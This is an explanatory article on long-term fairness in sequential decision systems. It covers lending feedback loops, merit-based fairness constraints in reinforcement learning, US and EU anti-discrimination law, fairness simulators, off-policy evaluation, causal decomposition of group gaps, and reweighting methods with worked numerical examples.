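A fairness rule could stop a lender from making any loans. Suppose group A has higher scores than group B, loans would raise scores in A and lower them in B, and the rule forbids any increase in the gap. Any loan to either group would widen the gap, so the bank could not lend to A or B.

Jabbari and Wang find that the lender can lose little of its profit over many rounds. Their *investment policies* prioritize raising scores, which can mean approving people whose loans lose money now but should raise their scores. The loss comes early, so the lender has time to recover it. A lender that gives up all its profit for three years and then earns as much as before loses 100% of its profit over three years but only 10% over thirty. The result comes from a deliberately simple model with a maximum score, so the advantaged group cannot keep increasing its lead.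 The model also assumes that profitable loans do not lower borrowers' expected scores.

Real lenders have less control over credit scores than they do in the model. Wages, schooling and illness also affect scores, so a bank could lend generously for years without closing a gap that it did little to create. The score may also measure creditworthiness less accurately in one group, in which case equal scores would not mean equal circumstances. A target for the final state also does not protect people whom the policy harms before that state is reached.

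### Should decisions follow merit?

Jabbari and colleagues took a different approach in their 2016 paper and compared actions instead of groups. Their rule uses Q*(s,a), the action value of a in state s if every later choice is optimal. A learning algorithm is fair if, with high probability, it satisfies the following condition in every state throughout training:

if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′), then P(choose a) ≥ P(choose a′).

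Jabbari and colleagues require that an algorithm never favour an action over one with a higher long-term reward, and that it choose equally good actions equally often. For example, an employer may favour recruiting from one population only if hiring from it brings more in the long run. They use long-term reward because a rule based on immediate reward would forbid short-term sacrifices, such as a first loan that loses money but creates a good customer.

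An optimal policy can satisfy this rule without losing reward by picking at random, in each state, among the actions with the highest Q*. Equally good actions then have equal chances, and a worse action is never more likely to be chosen than a better one. But the rule applies from a learner's first decision, before it has estimated Q*.

To show how this requirement hinders learning, Jabbari and colleagues construct a chain of states. In each state, the learner can go right to the next state or left back to the beginning. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Going right is better if the last reward is 1, but if it is 0.5, both actions are equally good and the learner must always choose them with equal probability. The learner cannot determine which case applies until it reaches the last state, so it must choose left or right with equal probability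 until then.

In a chain of 20 states, the learner needs 19 moves to the right in a row. If it picks each move by a fair coin flip, this takes 2²⁰ − 2 moves on average, or about a million. With 30 states it takes about a billion. In the 20-state chain, a learner without the fairness rule could go right 19 times to see what is at the end.

The general theorem is that a fair learner may need on the order of kⁿ steps to come close to the best policy when there are n states and k actions. Standard algorithms need a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

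Jabbari and colleagues then test two ways of relaxing the rule. *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the learner choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, up to a set margin. In the 20-state chain, a margin of ten percentage points would let it go right 55% of the time, which reduces the average from a million moves to about 190,000. With 30 states it would still need about 75 million, because the number of moves still grows exponentially with the number of states.

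*Approximate-action fairness* instead forbids the learner to favour one action over another only if the favoured action's Q* is lower by more than α. The learner may choose freely among actions of nearly equal value. This restores polynomial time in the number of states, because discounting makes a distant reward almost worthless. Far from the end of a long chain, the values of going left and right differ by less than α, so the learner can go right without breaking the rule.

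Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E³, meets this weaker standard. From a state it has too little data on, it takes random sequences of actions until it can estimate the value of each action there. It then discards actions that look clearly worse than the best one, and uses the rest either to collect reward or to reach other states it has too little data on.

Approximate-action fairness can still make learning very slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Any algorithm that satisfies it can need a number of steps that grows roughly as k to the power 1/(1 − γ), where k is the number of actions. With two actions, that factor is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, when γ = 0.9, and 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, when γ = 0.99. The rule is therefore practical for a learner that looks about ten steps ahead but not for one that looks a hundred steps ahead, even though long-term effects are the reason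 to use reinforcement learning. The guarantee for Fair-E³ is also loose, with a bound that grows with the fifth power of the number of states.

The rule protects people whom the other criteria can overlook. Jabbari and colleagues argue that a learner allowed to be unfair during training could badly mistreat the people it learns from, especially if training never ends. They see no obvious way to exempt even a small fraction of decisions from the rule without allowing discrimination against an equally small group.

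However, this definition has serious gaps as a standard of fairness between groups. Hu and colleagues object that it considers only the reward of each action and no demographic information. It also assumes that the reward is just. The bank earned one unit more from the scoring rule that denied everyone in B than from the rule that served both groups. If those two rules are the available actions, merit by Q-value forbids the bank to favour the one that lends to B. Approximate-action fairness with α of at least one unit would permit that choice but not require it.

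Cimpean and colleagues raise a similar objection about fraud detection. If more fraudulent transactions come from one continent, a system guided by reward may flag more customers there, and they doubt that the higher number of frauds alone justifies doing so. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that their rule permits a kind of discrimination, since an employer may choose group A whenever A is better but toss a coin whenever B is better. They consider the rule necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

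The rule also conflicts with the hiring study's exploring algorithm, which helped minority applicants by giving a bonus to people with unfamiliar backgrounds. Jabbari and colleagues point out that favouring uncertain options in this way often violates their definition, which generally requires a learner to treat such options alike. *Calibrated fairness*, which Reuel and Ma review, is a less drastic merit-based definition. It selects each group with a probability equal to the chance that the group offers the best candidate. If that chance is 60% for group A and 40% for group B, the employer picks from B 40% of the time, whereas a reward-maximiser may always pick from A.

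### Matching the definition to the decision

The most useful question is whether the decisions change what people can do later. A fraud check mostly inconveniences a customer for a day, so comparing how often the system wrongly stops members of each group over the whole period captures most of the harm. Loans, school places and medical treatment have lasting effects on a person's options, so the designer has reason to track the groups' condition, even if a bank cannot reasonably promise to equalise it.

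A designer can also combine criteria. Hu and colleagues require a short-term criterion throughout and treat the distance between the groups' distributions as a separate long-term goal. They use only one short-term criterion at a time because several may conflict. For lending, a sensible combination would limit the gap in overall approval rates among good borrowers and check that average scores in B do not fall. The check matters because a lender can satisfy a limit on gaps by levelling down or by making harmful loans.

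Cimpean and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify the right trade-off in advance. They train a set of policies with different balances between performance and several kinds of fairness, then let the people responsible choose among them. They measure fairness to groups and to similar individuals, and find that a policy can achieve either one without the other. Counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group, also requires a causal model.

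### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will feed into the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This would cover a bank that retrains its lending policy every month on repayments of its own loans. The requirement appears not to cover a policy that no longer learns, although its loans still change the borrowers who apply next year.

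The passage sets no numerical limit and does not choose among the criteria above. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on those two subjects. Companies have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

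American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Avoiding disparate impact does not require demographic parity, because an employer can defend unequal hiring rates by showing that the job needs the qualification it screens for, though this defence is weaker if a less harmful alternative exists.

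Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to remove this second form of liability. In April of that year, an executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group. The NCLC notes that the equal credit regulation had contained an "effects test" since 1977.

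The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, the agency argues that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic and that this phrase does not refer to effects. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Any measure that divides approvals by applications leaves out people who were discouraged from applying.

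The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact remains enforceable, citing their own states' laws and arguing that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress. A lender that operates in California or New York therefore still has good reason to measure unequal outcomes, even if its federal regulator no longer looks for them.

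Whether a policy may use the sensitive attribute depends on the purpose. Researchers often assume that it may. Hu and colleagues allow race as an input, and Jabbari and Wang prove that, in a single round, a lender can satisfy their limit on the score gap at the lowest cost by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But an American lender that sets a lower cut-off for one race risks a claim of intentional discrimination, however the dispute over disparate impact is resolved. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A cut-off written into software would be easy to find. Special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups used to give lenders more freedom to use sensitive attributes, but the new rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics in them.

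The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The permission covers testing and correcting a policy, but not deciding an individual's loan by ethnicity.

A cautious designer would therefore keep the attribute out of the policy's inputs and use it, where the law allows, to measure gaps and adjust training. In the United States, even adjusting training carries some legal risk, because a regulator might regard it as intentional discrimination. In the EU, companies must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This makes it difficult to check whether two groups' credit scores have converged, which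 may require many years of records.

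## Measuring a gap between groups and finding its cause

Before measuring anything, the bank should write down which groups it will compare, what counts as a benefit and how many years it will follow people. It then estimates each group's average outcome, with an uncertainty interval, and compares the result with what a very simple policy would have produced. It looks for a cause last, because the bank may not have caused all of the gap.

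Suppose the benefit is the change in a person's credit score over ten years. The bank estimates an average gain of 12 points in group A and 3 in group B, with standard errors of 1 and 2 points. The 95% intervals are 10 to 14 for A, −1 to 7 for B, and about 4.6 to 13.4 for the 9-point gap between them. Suppose also that if the bank had refused everyone, A would still have gained 4 points and B would have lost 3, a gap of 7 points. Lending therefore raised scores by 8 points in A and 6 in B, which accounts for only 2 points of the 9-point gap. Without this comparison, an engineer might attribute the whole gap to the lending policy.

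The period should be long enough for the effects to appear. A five-year loan that looks good after one year may default in the fourth.

A confidence interval will be too narrow if it treats ten decisions about one person as ten independent observations, so an engineer who estimates uncertainty by resampling the data should resample whole people. Feedback loops make this problem worse. In the urn model of policing, one city's history is a single run even if it contains thousands of patrols, and another run could have ended very differently. Trained policies also vary from one training run to the next, so Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, train each method several times from different random starting points and average the results.

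### Running the policy in a simulator

A bank can simulate ten years of a policy to find out whether it is fair, since waiting that long is impractical. D'Amour and colleagues at Google released a tool for this, ML-fairness-gym, with their 2020 paper *Fairness is not Static*. Each of its environments is a program that simulates how each decision affects an artificial population. Users can see facts that a real bank never learns, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and can rerun the simulation from any point with a different decision.

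The lending environment extends the one-round model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) compares a lender that maximises profit with one that also enforces equal opportunity. The equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-maximising lender. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Whether that group was better off depends on whether loans or scores count as the benefit, so the bank should decide this before it sees any results. Equal rates at every step also did not produce equal rates over the whole run, for the same reason that averaging daily approval rates is misleading.

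In the college environment, applicants can change their scores. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the example of preparation courses, which cost some students more than others. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores 70, and students who would have scored 65 take a course that adds 10 points. The college notices that some of its new students struggle, and raises the cut-off to 80. A well-qualified student who would score 75 without the course now needs it too. If the course costs a student from A one week's family income and a student from B three weeks', the college may still admit qualified students from both groups at the same rate, while those from B pay three times as much relative to their income. A one-step test treats the scores as fixed, so it doesn't detect this difference. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), which rebuilds the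 environments in newer software, measures the difference using *social burden*, the average cost that members of each group pay to gain admission.

The attention-allocation environment generalises the patrol problem. An agent divides a limited number of inspectors among several sites and sees only the incidents the inspectors find. The simulator also counts the incidents they miss, so an engineer can compare the share missed at each site, which they could not calculate from the inspectors' log alone.

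All these conclusions depend on what the designer assumed about people. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same fairness rule can reduce or increase inequality, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications. In the earlier lending example, the size of the default penalty determined whether loans harmed B. A simulation that used only one penalty would give a clear answer that might be wrong. It is better to run the simulation across the whole plausible range of penalties and report where the answer changes, which in that example is at 15 points.

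Designers also have to decide who stays in the population. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates lending in which applicants can stop applying after suffering repeated unjust refusals or seeing their peers suffer them. This can make a gap look smaller than it is. If half of group B scores 500 and half scores 600, and everyone at 500 stops applying, the average score of B's applicants rises from 550 to 600 although nobody's score has changed. To avoid this error, the bank should follow everyone who was in the group at the start.

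Most simulators also contain a single decision-maker, whereas in reality several banks, employers and schools affect the same people. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) want to model these institutions as separate agents, but note a lack of realistic environments that use the limited real-world data. On the project's *Environments* page, ML-fairness-gym's developers call their own environments toy examples and warn that good performance in one is in no way sufficient to certify a real system. In their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, they recommend using the simulations alongside real data and field tests.

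### Searching for the worst runs

Running a simulator at random shows how a policy usually behaves, but rare failures may not turn up. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for them deliberately. Their tool tests teams of cooperating software agents, such as three predators chasing one prey, and looks for runs in which the agents share the reward unevenly. It measures evenness with Jain's index,

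(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)),

where x is each agent's total reward. The index is 1 if all the agents earn the same and 1/n if one earns everything. Three agents earning 1, 1 and 0 score 4/6, or 0.67, which is the threshold for a failure in one of the three games.

FairTest first runs the trained policy thousands of times. It keeps runs that a classifier predicts to be unfair, and runs in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions, since a small disturbance there could change the outcome. It then makes new runs from these. One method returns to a recorded moment, slightly alters the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the policy continue. Another joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where the team was in a similar situation in both. FairTest then repeats the process with the most promising new runs.

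In a navigation game, FairTest found an average of 1,127 unfair runs, compared with 546 for the best rival method and 84 for random testing. Across all the games and training methods, it found 221% more unfair runs than the best rival. The true advantage is probably smaller. Each method was limited to 18,000 runs, but FairTest reported 20,592 failures in a foraging game, so its count must include runs beyond that limit.

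These counts also do not show how common unfairness is, because the tool deliberately looks for it. Random testing gives a better estimate. It found 84 failures in 18,000 runs, which suggests a rate of about 0.5%.

A bank could adapt Wang and Xie's search to test fairness between groups of people, which they did not do. It would replace Jain's index with the gap in return between groups A and B, then vary the applicants, default rates and economic conditions to find the ten-year runs with the largest gaps. Someone would have to check that those conditions could occur. The bank should also measure how much each group benefits, since Jain's index gives rewards of 3, 1 and 2 the same score as rewards of 6, 2 and 4.

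### Estimating a new policy from old records

The bank also has real data, but only from its old policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such data to estimate how a new policy would perform. A common method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to people whose treatment would have been more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

Suppose each record covers ten decisions about one person. The new policy approves every application with probability 0.5, whereas the old one approved with probability 0.6 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Each approval of someone in A multiplies that person's weight by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. In B the factors are 5 for an approval and 0.56 for a refusal. A person in B with one approval in ten gets a weight of about 0.025, and a person with five gets about 165. The weighted average of the returns is an unbiased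 estimate of the new policy's return, provided the bank knows the old probabilities and the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

A few people in B carry almost all the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this as n/E[w²], where n is the number of records and w is the weight. It is roughly the number of records collected under the new policy that would be equally informative. For one decision, E[w²] is 0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4 = 1.04 in A and 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 = 2.78 in B. Over ten decisions, these become 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.5, and 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000. With 10,000 records per group, the effective sample size is about 6,600 for A and 0.4 for B.

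Under the new policy, 17% of people in B would get at least seven approvals. The old log probably contains nobody like that, so we can't estimate how they would fare by reweighting it. The problem is also easy to overlook because software usually estimates the effective sample size from the weights in the log. That estimate can never fall below 1, and for B it would probably be well above the true figure because the people with the largest weights are missing.

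A partial remedy is to weight each year separately. A person's outcome in year three cannot depend on decisions in year four, so the weight for that outcome needs only the first three factors. B's effective sample size is then 3,600 for the first year, about 470 for the third and 60 for the fifth, but still below 1 for the tenth. The bank could report B's results for three years and acknowledge that it knows little about B's results over ten years.

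The bank can also use a model to simulate ten years under the new policy. The model needs estimates of how often each kind of applicant repays and how their score then changes. The log has plenty of data for this, with about 10,000 approvals in B, since 10,000 people each had ten decisions with a 10% chance of approval. The simulation works only if the recorded state contains everything that matters. If loan officers approved people in B partly because of a reassuring interview that nobody recorded, the model will overestimate how well everyone else would do. Importance weights would also be wrong, because the old approval probabilities would not account for the interview. Some methods use importance weights to correct errors in the model.

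If the officers refused everyone in B with a score below 600, the bank needs new data to learn what happens when such people get loans. Even a modest change in approvals would help. If the bank approved 20% of applications from B while collecting 10,000 new records, the effective sample size over ten decisions would be about 115. At 30%, it would be about 1,700. Random checks serve the same purpose in fraud detection. Cimpean and colleagues point out that a bank learns whether an unflagged transaction was fraudulent only through such a check or a customer's report. In lending, the extra approvals put borrowers at risk of default, so the bank should limit them to people whom a loan is reasonably likely to help.

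### Separating the bank's effect from everything else

The comparison with refusing everyone attributed 2 of the 9 points to lending. Lear and Zhang divide that part further, into the immediate effect of each decision and the effect of earlier decisions on where people are now. For the bank, the result might look like this:

| Part of the average gain over ten years | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
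| Direct effect of decisions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Delayed effect of decisions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Change if the bank refused everyone | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Lear and Zhang separate the first two rows by imagining a mixed policy. People move between states as they would under the bank's real policy, but at each step the calculation counts only the gain they would have made if the bank had refused them at that step. The direct effect is the real policy's total minus the mixed policy's total. The delayed effect is the mixed policy's total minus the total from refusing everyone. Suppose an earlier loan raised someone's score enough to get them a cheap credit card, which helps their score keep rising even if the bank refuses their next application. That later rise is part of the delayed effect.

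Lear and Zhang call the last row the *spurious effect* because it comes from the environment and not from the policy. The disadvantage is still real, and B's three-point loss could come from discrimination by other lenders.

The direct effect at each step equals the chance of approval multiplied by the extra gain from a loan, so an engineer can check whether group B benefits less because it gets fewer loans or because each loan helps less. Lear and Zhang connect this breakdown with *benefit fairness*, which requires that people who would gain equally from approval have the same chance of getting it. This rule removes the direct gap if the two groups reach states with the same potential benefits, but otherwise it can conflict with closing the gap.

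The method's formulas appear to contain a misprint and are worth checking before implementation. As printed, the direct effect uses A's mixed-policy value for both groups, but B's calculation should use B's own value. The two identical values cancel, and the "direct effect" becomes the entire gap.

Lear and Zhang tested the decomposition in the lending simulator, adding a random drift that moved scores up or down regardless of loans. In one of three settings, the groups started with identical scores but group B's scores were more likely to drift down, so a gap would open even if the bank never lent. Training to reduce the gap changed the direct effect more than the delayed one, which suggests that a policy can correct its immediate effects more easily than effects that build up over time. Their measure of benefit uses the cube of the score level, to reflect the idea that progress gets harder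 near the top. A move from level 8 to 9 counts 31 times as much as a move from 1 to 2, so gains in the group with higher scores have far more influence on the result.

With real data, the bank would need to know how people fare after a refusal, including people whose earlier loans had improved their scores. Credit bureaus help by tracking rejected applicants too, but the bank must have refused some people in each of those states. The division would also change if the baseline were the decisions of the bank's former loan officers instead of universal refusal.

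### Do the same decisions have different results?

None of this explains why a loan might help people in B less. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, compare people from different groups who are in the same state and receive the same decision. If their average results still differ, the environment itself treats the groups differently. For a reward R, the *natural direct effect* of group membership is

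Σ [E(R | A, s, a) − E(R | B, s, a)] × P(s, a | B),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The bracket is the difference between the groups in one state after one action, and the last term is how often that combination occurs in B.

Suppose the bank approves everyone with a high score and refuses everyone else, and refused applicants' scores stay the same. In A, 70% of people have high scores, compared with 40% in B. A loan raises the borrower's score by an average of 7 points in A and 4 in B. The average gain across everyone in the group is therefore 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points in A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in B, a gap of 3.3. The direct effect is (7 − 4) × 0.4 = 1.2 points. The other 2.1 points are the indirect effect, which arises because a smaller share of people in B have high scores and get loans.

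These shares depend on which group supplies the weights. Using A's 70% instead of B's 40% gives a direct effect of 2.1 and an indirect effect of 1.2. Both versions are valid, but the environment's share of the gap is nearly twice as large in one as in the other, so it is safer to report both.

Deng and colleagues say that an environment has *dynamics fairness* if group membership has no direct effect on either the reward or the next state. Any gap between the groups must then come from their different starting positions or from the policy's decisions. If the groups start in the same position, the decisions account for all of it. If the environment does treat the groups differently, making the same decisions for both will not generally produce equal long-term benefits, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the policy must compensate the disadvantaged group. An American lender that did this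 could face a claim of intentional discrimination.

A nonzero direct effect shows that dynamics fairness fails, but an effect of zero does not prove that it holds. Loans could help A more at high scores and B more at low scores, and the two differences could cancel out in the average. The engineer should look at each state separately before averaging.

The calculation also assumes that the state includes every relevant difference. If people in B have lower incomes than people in A with the same credit score, and the bank does not record income, the effect of income will appear as a direct effect of group membership. The 3-point difference between borrowers might shrink or disappear once income is in the data. If one group never receives a certain decision in a certain state, the groups' outcomes cannot be compared for that decision and state.

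Deng and colleagues ran 64 experiments in a version of the attention-allocation environment, in which an agent sends resources to incidents such as rat infestations in two communities. They varied how much the rewards or transitions favoured one community. The estimated effect was close to zero when neither community was favoured and grew with the size of the advantage. This shows that the formula recovers a known answer when the data include every cause, but a bank can rarely be sure that its data do.

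### Missing labels, small groups and too many tests

Even a simple comparison between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. American lenders run what *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the longest-running algorithmic fairness programmes, but they often have no record of an applicant's race. Analysts may then estimate race from surnames and addresses.

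Errors in those estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the bank approves 60% of A and 30% of B, the groups are equally large, and the analyst guesses correctly for 80% of the people in each. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% for people labelled A and 36% for those labelled B, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30. Dividing by 0.6 corrects it, but only if the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions. If the mislabelled people in B live in richer areas and have an approval rate of 50%, while the rest of B has a rate of 25%, the true gap is still 30 points, but the measured gap is 26 and the same correction raises it to 43. A bank can estimate the error by inviting a random sample of applicants to state their group, though those who answer may differ from those who refuse. Outsiders usually have neither labels nor logs and need experiments such as the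 paired adverts that researchers have used to test Meta.

Cimpean and colleagues allow a group to be defined by a combination of attributes, such as foreign women, and let one person belong to several groups. This can reveal a problem that separate comparisons by sex and nationality miss, but some combinations may contain very few people. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands already make 40 combinations. If the bank approves 12 of 40 applicants in one of them, the 30% approval rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 44%. Finding no significant gap for a group that small would be weak evidence that it is treated equally. Statistical models that use data from similar groups can narrow the interval, but they may also obscure a disadvantage specific to one combination.

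A bank can test a policy using many different groups, time periods and definitions of fairness, and keep testing until something passes. If an unfair policy has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. Choosing the policy with the smallest measured gap can also make it look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank trains 20 policies that all have a true gap of 8 points, and measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 2.4 points on average, although the chosen policy is no fairer than the others. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, argue that recent American efforts to regulate AI discrimination pay too little attention to whether measurements of bias are robust. A bank can guard against these problems by choosing its main measure in advance, reporting every test it ran and measuring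 the final policy again on data not used to choose it.

Testing continues after release because applicants and the economy change. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitors that update an assessment of fairness as each new decision arrives. Frequent checks produce false alarms unless the thresholds account for the number of checks. If a bank tests a perfectly fair policy every month, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within three years is 84%.

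## Changing how much each group counts in the objective

Once the bank has traced a gap to its own lending policy, it can train a new policy with a different objective. The simplest change is to multiply the results for group B by a weight. The scoring rule that denied everyone in B earned 180 units, all from A, while the rule that served both groups earned 171 from A and 8 from B. The second rule has the higher total if the weight is above 1.125.

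A designer can fix each group's weight before training, usually based on the group's size, or use a welfare function, which gives more weight to whichever group is worse off. Much of the evidence on fixed weights comes from ordinary classifiers, whose decisions don't affect the people who come next.

### Fixed weights for a classifier

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, propose weights for the examples from which a classifier learns. An example from group a with outcome y gets the weight

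w(a, y) = (number of examples in group a) / (number of examples in group a with outcome y).

Suppose the bank has records of 100 borrowers from each group. In A, 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. In B, 20 repaid and 80 defaulted.

| Examples | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 60 | 1.67 | 100 |
| A, defaulted | 40 | 2.50 | 100 |
| B, repaid | 20 | 5.00 | 100 |
| B, defaulted | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |

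Repayments and defaults now carry equal weight within each group. Without the weights, a classifier could get 80% of B right by predicting that everyone in B will default, but once the weights are applied, that prediction is correct for only half of B's total weight.

FairBalance does not make a small group count for more. If A had 600 repayments and 400 defaults, its weights would stay the same, and its weighted total would be 2,000 compared with B's 200. A variant divides each weight by the size of the group, so both groups count equally.

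The method aims at *equalised odds*, a stricter version of equal opportunity that also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Yu and colleagues show why unweighted training does not achieve this. In a logistic regression that has the group as an input, the average score in each group equals its share of repayments, which is 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B. Let c₁ be the average score of people who repay and c₀ that of people who default, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then 0.6c₁ + 0.4c₀ = 0.6 and 0.2c₁ + 0.8c₀ = 0.2, which is possible only if the model is perfect, with c₁ = 1 and c₀ = 0. After weighting, both equations become c₁ + c₀ = 1, so an imperfect model with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 can satisfy them.

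The weights make equalised odds possible but do not guarantee them. The method ensures only that the two averages in each group add up to 1. They could be 0.8 and 0.2 in A but 0.6 and 0.4 in B, and good borrowers in B would then score 0.2 lower on average than good borrowers in A.

Yu and colleagues tested the weights with logistic regression on eight datasets, using 30 random splits of each. On American census records, where the task is to predict a high income, the largest equal-opportunity gap between groups defined by sex and race fell from 0.19 to 0.08, while accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. An older scheme called Reweighing, which gives every group the same balance of outcomes as the whole dataset instead of an even balance, kept accuracy at 84% but left a gap of 0.17. On records of reoffending, FairBalance reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.07 and lowered accuracy by only one percentage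 point. Reweighing did better on some of the other datasets. When the researchers compared average scores instead of final decisions, Reweighing was in the top rank for equal opportunity on six datasets and FairBalance was on four.

For a lender, the main danger of these weights is that the same score can mean a different chance of repaying in each group. Suppose 100 people in B each have a 20% chance of repaying. The 20 who repay count 5 each and the 80 who default count 1.25 each, so the two outcomes have equal weight and the model gives these people a score of 50%. In A, a score of 50% corresponds to a 60% chance of repaying. A single cut-off of 50% approves people in A with at least a 60% chance and people in B with at least a 20% chance. Under the earlier assumptions about credit scores, a borrower with a 20% chance of repaying loses 14 points on average, so a lender could move closer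 to equalised odds by making loans that harm B.

### The same weights as rewards

A reinforcement-learning algorithm can use similar weights by multiplying its rewards. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, trained classifiers this way on 393,423 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The state is the text of a biography and the action is a guess at the profession. A correct guess earns +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by

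W = 1 / (2 × share of that gender within the profession).

About 91% of the nurses are women, so a guess about a female nurse has a weight of 0.55 and one about a male nurse has a weight of 5.5, which makes men and women each contribute half of the total weight for nurses. Another scheme also corrected for how common each profession is. Under that scheme, a male dietitian counted 224 times as much as a male professor, and the accuracy of PPO fell to 46%.

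The researchers measured fairness by the gap between men and women in the share of people correctly recognised, combined across professions. They compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms with ordinary supervised learning with the same weights applied. One of the three, LinUCB, is a bandit algorithm that, like the one in the hiring study, adds a bonus for uncertainty.

| Method | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with weights | Gender gap without weights | Gender gap with weights |
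|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 81.0% | 80.1% | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| PPO | 79.7% | 79.2% | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 80.1% | 79.2% | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| LinUCB | 78.4% | 74.6% | 15.5 | 12.2 |

The weights narrowed the gap for every method. Supervised learning saw the largest reduction and kept the highest accuracy. Another method, which removes gender information from the model's representation of the text, reached 80.8% accuracy with a gap of 8.5. Reinforcement learning therefore had no advantage over simpler methods here.

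LinUCB did better on a second dataset, where the task was to classify tweets as happy or sad and the groups were writers of African American and Standard American English. It reached 75.3% accuracy with a gap of 10.4, while weighted supervised learning reached 75.5% with a gap of 11.4. Unweighted supervised learning had a gap of 38.1.

The biography experiments showed two failures worth checking for elsewhere. PPO and deep Q-learning almost never recognised people in two of the rarest professions, which improved their fairness scores because a model that recognises no one in a profession has no gender gap there. LinUCB overcorrected for nurses, recognising women more often than men before weighting and men more often than women afterwards.

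Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, used weighted rewards to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. A correct result earned a larger reward if the patient's ethnic group was rare in the data. A wrong result brought a larger penalty if the patient's true COVID-19 status was the rarer one, regardless of ethnicity.

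The researchers trained the model on patients in Oxford and tested it at three other English hospital trusts. They report the standard deviation of the detection rate across ethnic groups, where zero means the rates are equal. In Birmingham it was 0.057 with the weights and 0.155 for a reinforcement-learning model without them. In Portsmouth it was 0.047 with the weights and 0.048 without them, so they made almost no difference there.

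A neural network trained with ordinary supervised learning and similar weights scored 0.070 in Birmingham, only slightly worse than the reinforcement-learning model's 0.057. The Birmingham sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference. The network also wrongly flagged far fewer patients without COVID-19, 28% compared with 43% for the reinforcement-learning model. For a hospital, the extra false alarms mean more isolation beds and more follow-up tests.

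Reinforcement learning compared better with supervised learning when Yang and colleagues used the weights to even out results across four hospital trusts. Its detection rates had a standard deviation of 0.010, compared with 0.014 for the best supervised method, and its false-alarm rates were also the most even. But the supervised method again had a lower false-alarm rate, at 32% compared with 38%.

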